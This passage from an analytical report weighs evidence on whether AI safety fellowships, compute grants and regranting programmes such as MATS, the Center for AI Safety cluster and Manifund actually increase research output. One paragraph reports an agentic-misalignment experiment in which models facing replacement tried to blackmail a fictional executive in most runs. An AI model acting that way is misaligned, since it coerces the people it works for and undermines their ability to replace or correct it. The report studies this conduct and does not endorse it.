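The fairest comparison would be between people on the waiting list and the lowest-ranked fellows, since the top fellows were probably stronger from the start. But this would miss what MATS does for its best fellows, who may produce most of its value. Because some people on the waiting list will have joined other programmes, the comparison would be a poor test of whether mentoring works but a good test of what would be lost if MATS closed.

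The order of applicants near the cutoff seems to be partly luck. A companion analysis of MATS's selection data (2026) found that information from applications explained only 8 to 34 per cent of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. Scores on a coding test helped predict who got in but not how mentors rated them afterwards. The analysis covered only people who had been admitted, so it doesn't show that rejected applicants were just as good. A test that separates strong applicants from weak ones can look useless when only the admitted applicants are compared.

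### Separating the mentor from the compute

Even a perfect comparison of fellows with rejected applicants would measure only the combined effect of the mentor, stipend, colleagues, office and compute that fellows get at the same time. Each of these may also be more useful because of the others. The invented figures below show the expected number of papers a junior researcher finishes in a year.

| | Without a compute grant | With a compute grant |
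|---|---|---|
| Without a mentor | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| With a mentor | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Together, the mentor and the compute add 0.8 papers. Compute adds 0.1 for a researcher working alone and 0.5 for one who already has a mentor. Both figures are correct, so compute has no single share of the 0.8. Programme records can't provide these estimates, because every fellow has both a mentor and compute. BlueDot's grantees are closer to having compute without a mentor, but they are different people working on smaller projects.

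In the 2024 survey, 82 per cent of alumni called their peers the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, and 72 per cent said the same of mentorship. Thirty per cent said they would have come without any stipend. Critics take this as a sign that such motivated people would have entered the field anyway, but it might equally mean that they valued the mentors and peers more than the money.

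In a survey of alumni from late 2025, 32 people credited MATS with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their CV and 24 with giving them professional connections. Compute isn't in the list of answers, but this is weak evidence that it didn't help, because a fellow who used $12,000 of GPU time to write a good paper might well credit MATS with improving their skills or CV. The survey was also voluntary, and alumni with successful careers were probably more likely to reply.

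MATS's growing budgets provide another possible test. The monthly compute budget for a technical fellow almost quadrupled from summer 2026 to winter 2027, while the stipend rose by less than a fifth. But if the winter fellows publish more, the cause could be better AI agents or different mentors.

MATS could learn more by randomising the compute budget. It could give half its technical fellows $8,000 a month and the other half $16,000, and let anyone on the smaller budget apply for more in an emergency. Mentors would still choose their fellows, which avoids MATS's main objection to random selection. With 60 fellows in each group, the standard error on the difference in the share who publish would be about 9 percentage points. After three cohorts it would be about 5, low enough to detect a large effect. Funders could then judge whether another $8,000 a month is better spent on compute or on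 admitting more fellows.

### Company agendas and company jobs

Anthropic's mentors lead projects that match the company's research priorities, and the company looks for applicants who would be interested in a full-time job there. It also uses the four-month fellowship to find out whom to hire, though a donor might count the fellows as external researchers. If many fellows accept jobs, the fellowship reduces the number of people who can test Anthropic's models without being paid by the company.

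The fellowship hasn't prevented findings that embarrass Anthropic. Fellows worked on agentic misalignment, in which a model deliberately harms the organisation it works for. In one 2025 experiment, a model with access to a fictional company's email learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs. But Anthropic wanted to study this subject, and the results for competitors were also bad. A fellow who wanted to study something outside the company's priorities might never have found a mentor.

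Independent programmes face some of the same pressure, since many of MATS's mentors work at AI companies. Critics say that the companies' demand for machine learning engineers has led MATS to favour technical skill over an understanding of why advanced AI might be dangerous. MATS agrees that more of its mentors now care mainly about how well fellows carry out research, and welcomes this. Only one respondent to its 2024 survey (1.4 per cent) worked on making AI more capable. But the survey counted safety jobs at AI companies as alignment work, so it doesn't show how many respondents had joined those companies.

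Whether a hire is a loss to outside research depends on what the person would have done instead. The pilot targeted mid-career engineers and other technical professionals moving into AI safety. If Anthropic hires someone who would have stayed at a software firm, the field gains a researcher and no university loses one. If she would have joined an academic laboratory, outside research loses her, though she still works on alignment.

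Donors who want more alignment researchers to stay outside the companies could pay for similar fellowships at universities and nonprofits. Because Anthropic's fellows rely mainly on open models and public APIs, $15,000 a month would buy the same compute anywhere. Mentors would be harder to find, since many of the best qualified work for the companies.

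## Does the funding change research output?

MATS and Anthropic can count the papers their fellows have written, but not the papers the same people would have written without a fellowship. Donors who pay for compute face the same problem. If 100 papers acknowledge a donor for GPU time, the number written because of her funding could be far smaller.

### The gain from 100 funded papers

Suppose a donor spends $1 million on grants that fund 100 papers. Without the grants, 60 of the papers would have appeared at the same time, because the researchers would have used a university cluster or found another donor. Another 20 would have appeared a year later, and the last 20 would never have appeared. The grants therefore added 20 papers and brought 20 forward by a year. They cost $10,000 per funded paper but $50,000 per additional paper.

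Publishing a paper sooner also has value. If a paper loses a fifth of its value when it is delayed a year, publishing 20 of them a year sooner is worth as much as writing 4 new ones, and her total gain is 24. If it loses half its value, her total gain is 30. The higher figure may suit alignment research better, since a finding about a model matters less once the company has retired that model.

Counting all 20 new papers overstates the gain, because the researchers would have done other work without the grant. If they would have written 10 other papers of about the same quality, the gain from this group is only 10. But other funders would have paid for some of the 60 papers and can now give that money to someone else, so the donor may also deserve credit for papers that don't mention her.

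A count of papers also misses changes in what researchers study. The researcher who settled for a small open-weight model because she couldn't afford to test frontier agents would write one paper either way, so a count would show no gain from funding the more valuable study. A count doesn't show whether funding improved the answer to the same question, either. The chatbot study is much more likely to catch rare behaviour with 20 samples per question than with 5, but a conference might accept either version.

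### The Center for AI Safety's 109 papers

The free GPU cluster in Oracle's cloud opened in February 2023. That November, the Center for AI Safety (2023) credited it with 32 papers from 63 projects. A year later, the Center for AI Safety (2024) reported a total of 109 papers with more than 4,000 citations, or about 37 per paper.

In 2023 the Center also surveyed the laboratories that used the cluster. Of those that replied, 70 per cent said their project wouldn't have been possible in its current scope without the cluster, and the other 30 per cent said it significantly accelerated their work. None said the project would have gone ahead unchanged, although that was the most common outcome in the example of 100 papers.

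These answers are some evidence that the GPUs helped, but they probably overstate how much. The Center didn't publish the number of replies, and laboratories that got little from the cluster had less reason to respond. All the laboratories relied on the Center for further access. The answer "Not possible in its current scope" also covers small differences, since a researcher who would otherwise have tested three models instead of four could honestly choose it.

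Renting 256 A100s at $2.10 an hour from February 2023 to the end of 2024 would have cost about $9 million, or $83,000 per paper. The true cost per paper is probably lower, because some projects hadn't finished and the Center may pay less than the rental price. But if only a fifth of the papers would not have been written otherwise, as in the example, each of those would have cost more than $400,000.

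The count includes work by the Center for AI Safety's own staff. The Center's page on the cluster lists several projects under its director, Dan Hendrycks. The attacks on GPT-4's safety training and a benchmark of ethical behaviour called MACHIAVELLI appear both on that page and among the Center's own research achievements for 2023. An estimate of what the cluster did for outside researchers should exclude such papers, since the Center would presumably have found GPUs for its own staff anyway.

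A paper's presence on the list also shows little about how much the cluster contributed to it. DecodingTrust, which won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS 2023, assessed the trustworthiness of OpenAI's GPT models, including GPT-4. OpenAI has never released GPT-4's parameters, so nobody could have run that model on the Center's GPUs, and the cluster can have supplied only part of the compute behind the paper.

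### Manifund's 53-fold return

Manifund (2026) measures the success of its 2023 grant to Timaeus in money. It treats early donors like investors in a start-up and calculates how much their stake would have grown. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023, including about $143,000 from Manifund's regrantors and $455,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In June 2026 it announced its merger into Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund thinks roughly half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus, but credits Timaeus with only 20 per cent of the money in case Geoffrey Irving deserves much of the credit. The return is therefore

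0.2 × $160,000,000 / $599,700 = 53.4

At that rate, the regrantors' $143,000 has become $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund reports as its entire regranting budget to date. The arithmetic is correct, but other reasonable assumptions give very different answers.

| Assumption | Return |
|---|---|
| Manifund's version | 53 |
| Timaeus gets half the credit for Resolution's grant | 133 |
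| Timaeus gets 10 per cent of the credit | 27 |
| Only Resolution's base grant of $108 million counts | 36 |
| Donors receive 20 per cent of the equity each year | 27 |
| Every dollar given to Timaeus in 2023 and 2025 earns equal credit | 8 |

The row on equity concerns "impact equity", a share of the credit for whatever the organisation achieves. Manifund imagines that donors buy this equity and assumes that the organisation sells the same amount each year. If that means the same number of shares, the price of a share rises 53-fold and Manifund's answer stands. If it means the same percentage, say 20 per cent, the new shares issued in 2024, 2025 and 2026 dilute the first donors' stake to about half its original size, which halves their return.

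In the last row, the regrantors share credit with the donors who kept Timaeus going. Coefficient Giving gave Timaeus $3.5 million in 2025. If every dollar counts equally, the regrantors' $143,000 is worth about $1.1 million, far short of the $5.2 million. Including the donations Timaeus received in 2024 would lower the return further.

All six versions use later funding as a stand-in for impact. Investors in a start-up can sell their shares for more when its value rises, but Resolution's $160 million is the amount it has to spend on research, not the value of that research. If Resolution discovered nothing useful, the calculated return would still be 53. Manifund also estimates a tenfold return on its $335,000 for Apollo Research, based on a guess that the organisation raised about $20 million in 2026. Apollo's tests for deceptive AI may have done more good than Timaeus's research, but the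 calculation doesn't measure that.

Early funding can also attract later funding without improving the research. *The Matthew Effect in Science Funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared early-career scientists in the Netherlands who had narrowly won or missed a grant. Reviewers had given the two groups nearly identical scores, yet the winners received more than twice as much research funding over the next eight years. A large later grant is therefore weak evidence that the first donor found an unusually good project.

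Manifund's calculation also leaves out what would have happened without the grant. Jesse Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have received its later funding anyway, and Coefficient Giving would have spent its money on other AI safety work if Resolution hadn't existed. If there was a 20 per cent chance that Timaeus would never have started without the regrantors, and Resolution will use its money 10 per cent better than the next-best recipient, the $7.6 million falls to about $153,000, slightly more than the regrantors gave. If both figures were 50 per cent, it would be $1.9 million. Nobody knows either figure, so the grant could have roughly broken even or done very well.

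These sums leave out the months that the grant saved Timaeus, which is the benefit with the most direct evidence. Manifund argues that even three months could matter a great deal, citing a forecast in which the leading AI company is only three months ahead of its rivals when it fully automates AI research. The argument works if Timaeus is still three months further along at that point than it would have been without the grant. The benefit would be smaller if the extra money and staff at Resolution would have made up for a later start.

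### The argument from a few big successes

Manifund argues that a few successes can justify its whole programme. The Timaeus grant alone would justify it if the estimate were right, even though Manifund chose this example in retrospect.

The estimate is less trustworthy because Manifund chose the highest of many rough estimates. That estimate is probably too high, as are the scores of the AI agents' top-scoring training methods.

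Luck could also explain one big success. Regrantors have funded 201 projects. If each had a 1 per cent chance of becoming the next Timaeus, regardless of who chose it, there would be an 87 per cent chance of at least one such success. If a success of that size occurs once per $5.2 million of funding on average, a $2 million round has only about a 32 per cent chance of including one.

Some of the smaller successes on Manifund's list are easier to connect to a grant. Joseph Bloom had been working independently for six months when regrantors gave him $25,000, which paid for six more. He used the money to release SAE Lens, a software library for studying models' internals. He might have found another funder, but the release can be traced to work the grant paid for.

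Hendrycks gave $190,000 from his Manifund budget to WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. A PhD student and an undergraduate used the money to pay consultants to write the questions. Manifund lists WMDP as one of its best grants, and the Center for AI Safety lists it among its own research for 2024, so a donor could easily count the same success twice, as with Timaeus's work.

A commenter on Manifund's Timaeus post suggested that when a large funder supports a project, part of its grant should repay the small funder who funded it first, much as Lightcone Commons reimburses its grantors. Good projects would start sooner, but the scheme would mostly reward grants whose only benefit was speed. A small funder who backed a project no large funder wanted to support would get nothing back, even if the research turned out to be good.

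### What GPUs add to citations

In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for a statistical link between GPUs and published work, an approach that doesn't rely on funders' accounts of their own grants. They studied 5,889 papers on foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many tasks) accepted by eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024. They used a language model to extract GPU details from the papers and surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers.

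The median paper used four GPUs, but the mean was 46 because a few projects used far more. In the survey, the median project lasted 123 days. Running four A100s continuously for that long would use about 11,800 GPU-hours and cost about $25,000 at $2.10 per GPU-hour. Most projects would need less because GPUs are often idle, so a medium-sized grant could cover the typical project's GPU time.

Citations correlated only modestly with the number of GPUs, but more strongly with total processing power. Hao and colleagues also report that the eight conferences accepted papers that used more GPUs more often, but only ICLR publishes its rejected papers. Rejected ICLR papers used fewer GPUs on average than accepted ones, though the range was very similar in both groups.

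*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) covers 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on natural language processing. It measures each paper's GPU capability by multiplying the number of GPUs in the paper's largest reported setup by the chip's theoretical speed. The median in 2025 was equivalent to four A100s.

They then ranked papers by citations against others on the same topic from the same year. After adjusting for conference, team size and the number of organisations involved, they found that papers with ten times the GPU capability ranked 3.52 percentile points higher on average (95 per cent confidence interval 1.27 to 5.77).

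Adding GPU capability to the statistical model raised R², the share of the variation in rank that the model explains, by 0.0042, or less than half a percentage point. Knowing how many GPUs a paper used therefore barely helps predict its rank. The GPUs may still have been useful, since citations depend on so many other things that even a worthwhile improvement would explain little of the variation.

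GPUs look more valuable when the measure is raw citation counts. Ten times the GPU capability was associated with 61 per cent more expected citations. A few papers receive a large share of all citations, so GPUs could raise the average a lot by helping those few while barely changing the typical paper's rank. That would fit Manifund's view that most of the value comes from a few successes.

Other results from the same study are less favourable. Each year from 2020 to 2023, the 20 per cent of papers with the most GPU capability accounted for 84 to 90 per cent of the total capability but at most 32 per cent of the citations. More than 85 per cent of these papers were outside the top tenth by citations. When Chen, Bao and colleagues used a citation ranking from OpenAlex, a public database of research, the gain from ten times the capability fell to 1.26 points, and they couldn't rule out that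 it was zero.

### Why these studies can't settle the question

Many papers don't say which GPUs their authors used. Only 5,360 of the 13,921 language-processing papers gave both the type and the number. The citation results come from 2,194 of those, published from 2020 to 2023, because newer papers had had less time to be cited. In the foundation-model study, only 16.5 per cent of papers stated the number of GPUs.

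These gaps in GPU reporting could bias the results in either direction. If researchers with one GPU mention it only in their most careful papers, while large laboratories always describe their clusters, the one-GPU papers in the sample would be better than one-GPU papers in general, and extra GPUs would seem to help less than they do. If careless authors with large clusters left out the details instead, extra GPUs would seem to help more than they do. Chen, Bao and colleagues found that the type of organisation added little to predictions of which papers reported GPUs, but they couldn't check how careful the authors were.

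Even the reported numbers are often wrong. For 140 papers, Hao and colleagues could compare the number of GPUs reported in the paper with what the author told them. Forty-six per cent of authors had used more GPUs than they reported, partly for experiments left out of the paper, and 15 per cent had used fewer. Random errors make a relationship look weaker than it is. If errors accounted for a quarter of the variation in measured GPU capability, a true gain of 4.7 percentile points would be estimated as about 3.5.

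Confounding probably makes the GPUs look more useful than they are, because factors such as a laboratory's reputation attract both GPU grants and citations. For 2,077 papers, Chen, Bao and colleagues had data on the authors' earlier citations, the team's experience and the visibility of their institutions. Adjusting for these reduced the gain by about an eighth, from 3.13 points to 2.74. A good idea might also attract both a grant and citations, but no database records how good an idea was before the work began.

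The ranking method also misses any benefit from researchers moving to better questions. Chen, Bao and colleagues compare each paper only with others on the same topic, so if GPUs let a researcher move from grammar to AI agents, her new paper could address a far better question and still rank in the middle. Both studies look mainly at papers that conferences accepted, so they can't show how many projects never produced a paper because there weren't enough GPUs.

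Neither study measures spending on API credits. A team that tests Claude through the API uses plenty of compute, but it runs on someone else's GPUs, which the paper usually doesn't mention. Hao and colleagues asked authors about their API costs but didn't report the answers. The studies also don't separate alignment research from the rest of the field. An alignment result that persuades a company to change how it trains its models could matter a great deal without attracting many citations, and some alignment research appears only as forum posts.

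### Grant applicants near the cutoff

Comparing narrow winners with narrow losers avoids much of the confounding, as Bol and colleagues did in the Netherlands. Jacob and Lefgren (2011) used a similar approach in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, a study of applicants to the US National Institutes of Health. Reviewers score the applications, and the agency mostly funds the highest-scoring ones until the money runs out. Applicants just above and just below the funding cutoff should be about equally good, so a difference in their later output probably comes from the grant.

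Jacob and Lefgren found that a standard grant, worth about $1.7 million, led to only about one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7 per cent. They think the effect was small because unsuccessful applicants often found money elsewhere.

Small compute grants might change research output more than biology grants do. A biologist who loses one grant usually still has a salary, a laboratory and other agencies to apply to, while an independent researcher without savings may give up alignment research if nobody pays for her experiments. Comparing funded and rejected applicants also understates the benefit to the field. If a foundation funds someone who narrowly missed a government grant, it may have to turn away another researcher, and the comparison leaves out the papers that researcher would have written.

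Recipients usually report a much larger effect. *What We Learned Doing Fast Grants* (Collison, Cowen and Hsu, 2021) describes a survey of scientists funded by Fast Grants, a programme that paid for urgent Covid-19 research in 2020. In the survey, 64 per cent said the work wouldn't have happened without the grant, and another 32 per cent said it had sped them up by a few months. As in the Center for AI Safety's survey, hardly anyone thought the money had made no difference.

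These recipients could not know what would have happened if Fast Grants had turned them down, and they had reason to be grateful, though they could be right because most funders were too slow for a pandemic. The survey is more informative about what researchers choose to study. Seventy-eight per cent said they would change their research programme "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding without constraints. A funder could therefore change what they study by relaxing its conditions, without giving them more money.

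Alignment funders could already make a small comparison of this kind. The Alignment Project funded 60 of its 101 finalists, and it could check in 2028 how many of the other 41 had carried out their proposed research anyway. With so few finalists, a gap of less than about 20 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The panel also judged the winners' proposals to be better.

### A lottery among borderline applicants

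A lottery would remove that last problem. Suppose a funder has 300 applications and enough money for 100 grants of $10,000. Reviewers fund the best 60 outright and reject the weakest 160, and the funder draws 40 winners at random from the remaining 80. Since reviewers can't confidently rank those 80, choosing among them by chance should lower the quality of the funded work only slightly. The grants would cost the same as without a lottery.

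The number of applicants needed depends on how large an effect the funder wants to detect. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ is the share of losers who publish within two years and *p*₂ is the share of winners who do.

| Losers who publish | Winners who publish | Applicants in each group | Cost of the winners' grants |
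|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 90 | $0.9 million |
| 50% | 65% | 170 | $1.7 million |
| 50% | 60% | 385 | $3.9 million |

A single round with 40 winners would be far too small, so several funders would have to pool their borderline applicants or run the lottery for several years. Money is less of an obstacle, since even the largest version costs about a third of what Coefficient Giving committed on an average day in August 2026.

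Publication shouldn't be the only outcome measured. The funder could record when each applicant first released results, to see whether the grants saved time. Before the draw, applicants could describe what they would study with the grant and without it. Reviewers who didn't know who had won could later compare these plans with the finished work and judge how convincing the results were. The funder should also ask applicants who lost the draw whether they got money or compute elsewhere. If most did, the grants added little to what applicants could have got anyway, though the other funders might have had to turn someone else away.

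Applicants who don't receive grants have even less reason to answer a survey than MATS's alumni, most of whom didn't answer one in 2024. The funder could pay every applicant $100 to reply, which would cost $77,000 in the largest version of the study. It could also find most papers, code and forum posts through public searches, even for applicants who didn't reply.

The lottery would test the value of grants to borderline applicants, not to the strongest ones, who get funded in every round. That would help a donor decide whether to expand a programme, because extra money would go to people near the cutoff. It would be less useful for deciding whether to close the programme.

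It also couldn't test whether grants produce rare, large successes. If a grant raised the chance of starting another Timaeus from 0.5 to 1 per cent, each group would need about 4,700 applicants to detect the difference, and Manifund's regrantors had made only 331 grants by July 2026. Manifund could more easily learn something about regrantors' judgement by asking each of them to list the projects they almost funded. If the funded projects did much better over the next few years than the rejected ones, and the rejected ones had found money elsewhere, luck and early funding would be less likely to explain the difference.
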